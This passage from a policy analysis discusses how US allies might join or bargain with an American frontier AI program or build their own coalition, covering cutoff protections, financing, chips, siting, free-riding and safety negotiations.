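A transatlantic bargain on AI looked unlikely even before the June order. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that strongly supports the alliance, wrote in an April briefing that a grand agreement "appears unfeasible". It blamed unpredictable American policy, disagreements about China, and the failure of both Joe Biden and Donald Trump to give enough weight to allied interests. Howell (2026) quotes the briefing in *Pax Silica*, a left-wing critique of American technology policy.

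After June, allies would want protection against one department cutting them off within hours under powers it already has. A letter from the president would not remove those powers. An act of Congress could, for example by exempting members of the program from sudden license requirements or guaranteeing them 90 days' notice. A later Congress might repeal it, but that would take time and happen in public. A treaty would be a stronger commitment, though presidents have withdrawn from treaties.

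A copy of the weights on allied soil, as with Gemini in Britain, would protect an ally better than a promise. The agreement should also require the program to deliver each new version within a few months of finishing it.

Allies could also pay in stages. Belfield's partnership would decide on each new cluster separately, roughly every one or two years, so if Washington withheld a model, its partners could refuse to pay for the next cluster. The 1964 agreement provided for an impartial tribunal to settle legal disputes, and an AI program could have one too. It would help with arguments about money, but it probably couldn't stop a president who believed national security was at stake.

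Tying supplies to access in advance might help. If South Korea's agreement to send memory lapsed automatically when it lost access to the models, its president would not have to decide to retaliate during a crisis. Washington would know this when it considered a cutoff. It could still threaten to withdraw troops, so the arrangement would work better for the Netherlands than for South Korea.

### Why Washington might refuse to share

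The usual arguments for including allies are weaker than they were in 2024. Belfield puts cost-sharing first because he expected the largest clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But American companies have proved willing to pay. Brookings reports that five of them may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. A combined allied contribution of €50 billion a year, more than any ally has proposed, would add only about 8 percent.

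The US government can also buy much of what it needs. ASML and Samsung already sell to American customers and their suppliers, and researchers already move to California, and the US government doesn't give anyone a vote in return.

Security gives officials another reason to refuse. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that foreign powers have probably penetrated the American laboratories, and that China could sabotage the program's data centers through existing supply chains. Someone who believes this will not want to give eight more governments access. Belfield recalls that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs was a British citizen. He answers that the United States already shares its most sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and that it would run the security of the joint clusters itself. His answer is reasonable for those four countries but weaker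 for a larger group.

The hardest objection is that an American president may not want to share the benefits or the control. If officials believed that the program would give the United States a decisive military and economic advantage, they would see any sharing as a loss. Forethought's draft relies on the same belief to make allies act. Governments that feared complete loss of power might refuse to supply machines, ban their citizens from working on American projects or threaten to sell to China. MacAskill argues that these threats might not need to be very believable, because the treaty would leave the US in charge of nearly everything. But a president who thought the allies were bluffing would have little reason to accept kill switches in nine capitals.

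Washington might still want allies in the program for political reasons. Belfield argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a joint program, because it would be hard to persuade several governments to join such an attack in secret. That reassurance could help an American government that wanted an agreement with China to slow down, but it probably would not matter to one that only wanted to win.

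### Canada looks to Europe

Canada has done the most to prepare a political coalition without the United States. At Davos, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for cooperation among democracies so they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* quotes the line and proposes a British-Canadian partnership to speed up the use of AI in industry and the armed forces.

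Carney also called off talks with the White House and announced that Canada and the EU would discuss a much deeper security and economic partnership in the fall, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. At the end of August, RANE's *Canada Seeks to Deepen EU Ties to Offset Hostile U.S* (2026) reported that Carney would be the guest of honor at Ursula von der Leyen's annual address in Strasbourg on September 16 and speak to the European Parliament the next day, with a Canada–EU summit in October. RANE expected closer ties to stop well short of economic integration that could replace the United States. Most of this diplomacy concerns trade and defense, and AI is a small part of it.

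Canada's AI cooperation with Germany is more concrete. The two countries launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Their declaration mentions possible work with LawZero, a Canadian research organization that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI.

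The Canadian developer Cohere has also merged with the German company Aleph Alpha. Hemmadi (2026), in *Europe and Canada together can form major market for innovative firms*, reports that Canada's finance minister presented the merger as an example of what the countries could do together. The German software company SAP sells AI jointly with Cohere, which gives Cohere access to many European businesses. The merged company would probably be harder for an American program to acquire, since the Canadian and German governments would both have reasons to object. But Cohere makes models for business customers and has not tried to match the largest American models. It could be a good supplier for a domestic reserve, but even with much more money and computing power it would not quickly become a frontier developer.

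### Who wants to pool, and for what

People who call for an allied coalition want different things. The coalition that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei proposed to the G7 would include the United States and mainly set rules. Hassabis has also suggested for years that countries should do the last stages of AGI research together, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The Logic's *Canada signs deals to join forces with EU on AI* reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said allies who believe in liberal democracy must lead the development of AI. All three run AI companies that could benefit from what they recommend.

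Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Bengio, make the most ambitious case in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They think middle powers could train frontier models within a few years by combining their computers and researchers. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of them now live in California, though, and would have to be willing to go home.

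Brookings and Chatham House propose something more limited. Brookings wants a coalition to pool large training runs, testing and computing, and let companies build their own products on top. The coalition would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where customers care who controls the system, and would use American or Chinese open models wherever that was safe and cheap. Its first project could grow out of Noetra's work on robots. Chatham House wants Britain to invest in open-source developers in Europe and the Commonwealth, so that allies can share technology that none of them could fund alone. Neither proposal is designed to create a competitor to GPT or Claude, though one might still emerge.

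### Could a coalition reach the frontier?

Money would be the easiest problem to solve. If a frontier laboratory cost €20 billion a year and the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea split the bill by economic output, Britain would pay roughly €2.4 billion and Canada €1.4 billion. Brookings points out that governments can also help as customers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1 percent of that would bring in another €20 billion in sales. But officials would have to want the product, and trade rules limit how far they can favor it.

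Chips would be much harder to secure. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China has 15 percent, and everyone else shares the remaining 10 percent. Nearly all of the coalition's new chips would be American designs. Brookings thinks Washington might attach conditions to their sale, or use military relationships to discourage countries from joining. It suggests buying and stockpiling chips together, supporting Samsung and the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, and keeping open models in reserve. It concedes that none of this would close the gap at the frontier.

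Still, a coalition could resist pressure better than any of its members alone. France could do little by itself if the US refused to sell it chips. But if France belonged to a group with South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the US would have to consider its own supplies of memory chips and chipmaking machines. That leverage depends on South Korea and Japan risking their own defense for the sake of a French data center, and they might well decline.

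The coalition would also need a site. Belfield mentions Canada, France and Scandinavia as places with plenty of cheap electricity. The chips should be close together, because spreading them out slows training. In one experiment he cites, training a small model across separate locations took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. But if one country hosted all the chips, the other members would have to trust it not to take them in an emergency, much as they now have to trust Washington. Dividing the chips among the members would reduce that worry but make training slower.

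The success of earlier European projects has depended on who led them. Airbus worked because a company with its own finances was responsible for building aircraft and had firm orders for them. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and produced no real competitor to the American companies. Mistral would be the obvious company to lead an AI version of Airbus, and Samsung's investment already gives South Korea an interest in Mistral's success. Other governments might buy shares in proportion to their contributions, as Intelsat's members did. France would then have to accept that Mistral, its national champion, was no longer mainly French-owned.

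Members of a successful coalition would also be tempted to leave. Suppose five equal members share a €20 billion program, the coalition publishes its weights, and each member gets €6 billion of value from them. Each pays €4 billion and comes out €2 billion ahead. If one member stops paying, it still gets the €6 billion, while the other four each pay €5 billion and come out only €1 billion ahead. If a second member stops paying, the remaining three each pay almost €6.7 billion and lose money, so the program collapses.

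Brookings recommends the usual solution, which is to give access only to those who contribute. A frontier coalition that did this could not publish its best weights. Governments that fear a cutoff value Mistral in large part for its openness, so coalition members would need private copies of the weights and a permanent right to use them.

Washington could also encourage members to leave. It could offer Japan's banks steady access to the best American models on condition that Japan stopped funding the coalition. In 1964 the US used Canada, Australia and Japan to limit Europe's influence in Intelsat, and a similar approach might work again. A coalition is most vulnerable to this in its early years, when members are paying for it but it has not yet produced a model.

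### A partner in safety, or another racer

Allied governments could use a program of their own to bargain for safeguards. They might offer to slow down if the American program accepted outside inspections, or ask for shared safety tests before either side trained a more powerful model. A government that could build a competing model would have more to offer than Britain does in its Manchester Compact, which calls for similar checks but gives Washington little reason to agree.

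A separate allied program would have the most bargaining power when it was close to the frontier, which is also when it would add most to the race. If it were two months behind, American officials might listen to the allies, or they might cut their own testing to stay ahead. Forethought's list of threats that allies could make includes cutting corners and racing faster unless the United States agrees to a joint project. That threat might work, but carrying it out could be disastrous.

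Joining the American program would keep allies from becoming competitors, but it would not necessarily end the race with China. In 2024, Amodei described a strategy in which democracies would build powerful AI quickly, isolate their adversaries and offer them benefits for giving up the contest. *The Hopium Wars* criticizes this as a race to AGI under another name. The criticism is fair if the coalition's main purpose is to stay ahead. Belfield's reply is the best one. He argues that a large combined lead would leave time for testing, and that allied governments would ask questions before the program took a serious risk. But allies without votes could still be ignored.

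There may be a less dangerous way to get some bargaining power. MacAskill suggests that democracies outside the United States could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. Washington would then have a reason to negotiate, because it would want the chips and the coalition could use them to train a rival model if talks failed. In the meantime, the coalition would not have to train anything near the frontier. It could rent the chips out for science or for running existing models, and let others inspect them to check that nobody was secretly training a rival. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, so the coalition would have to replace them often, which would be expensive. Washington could also block the sales once it understood what the chips were for.
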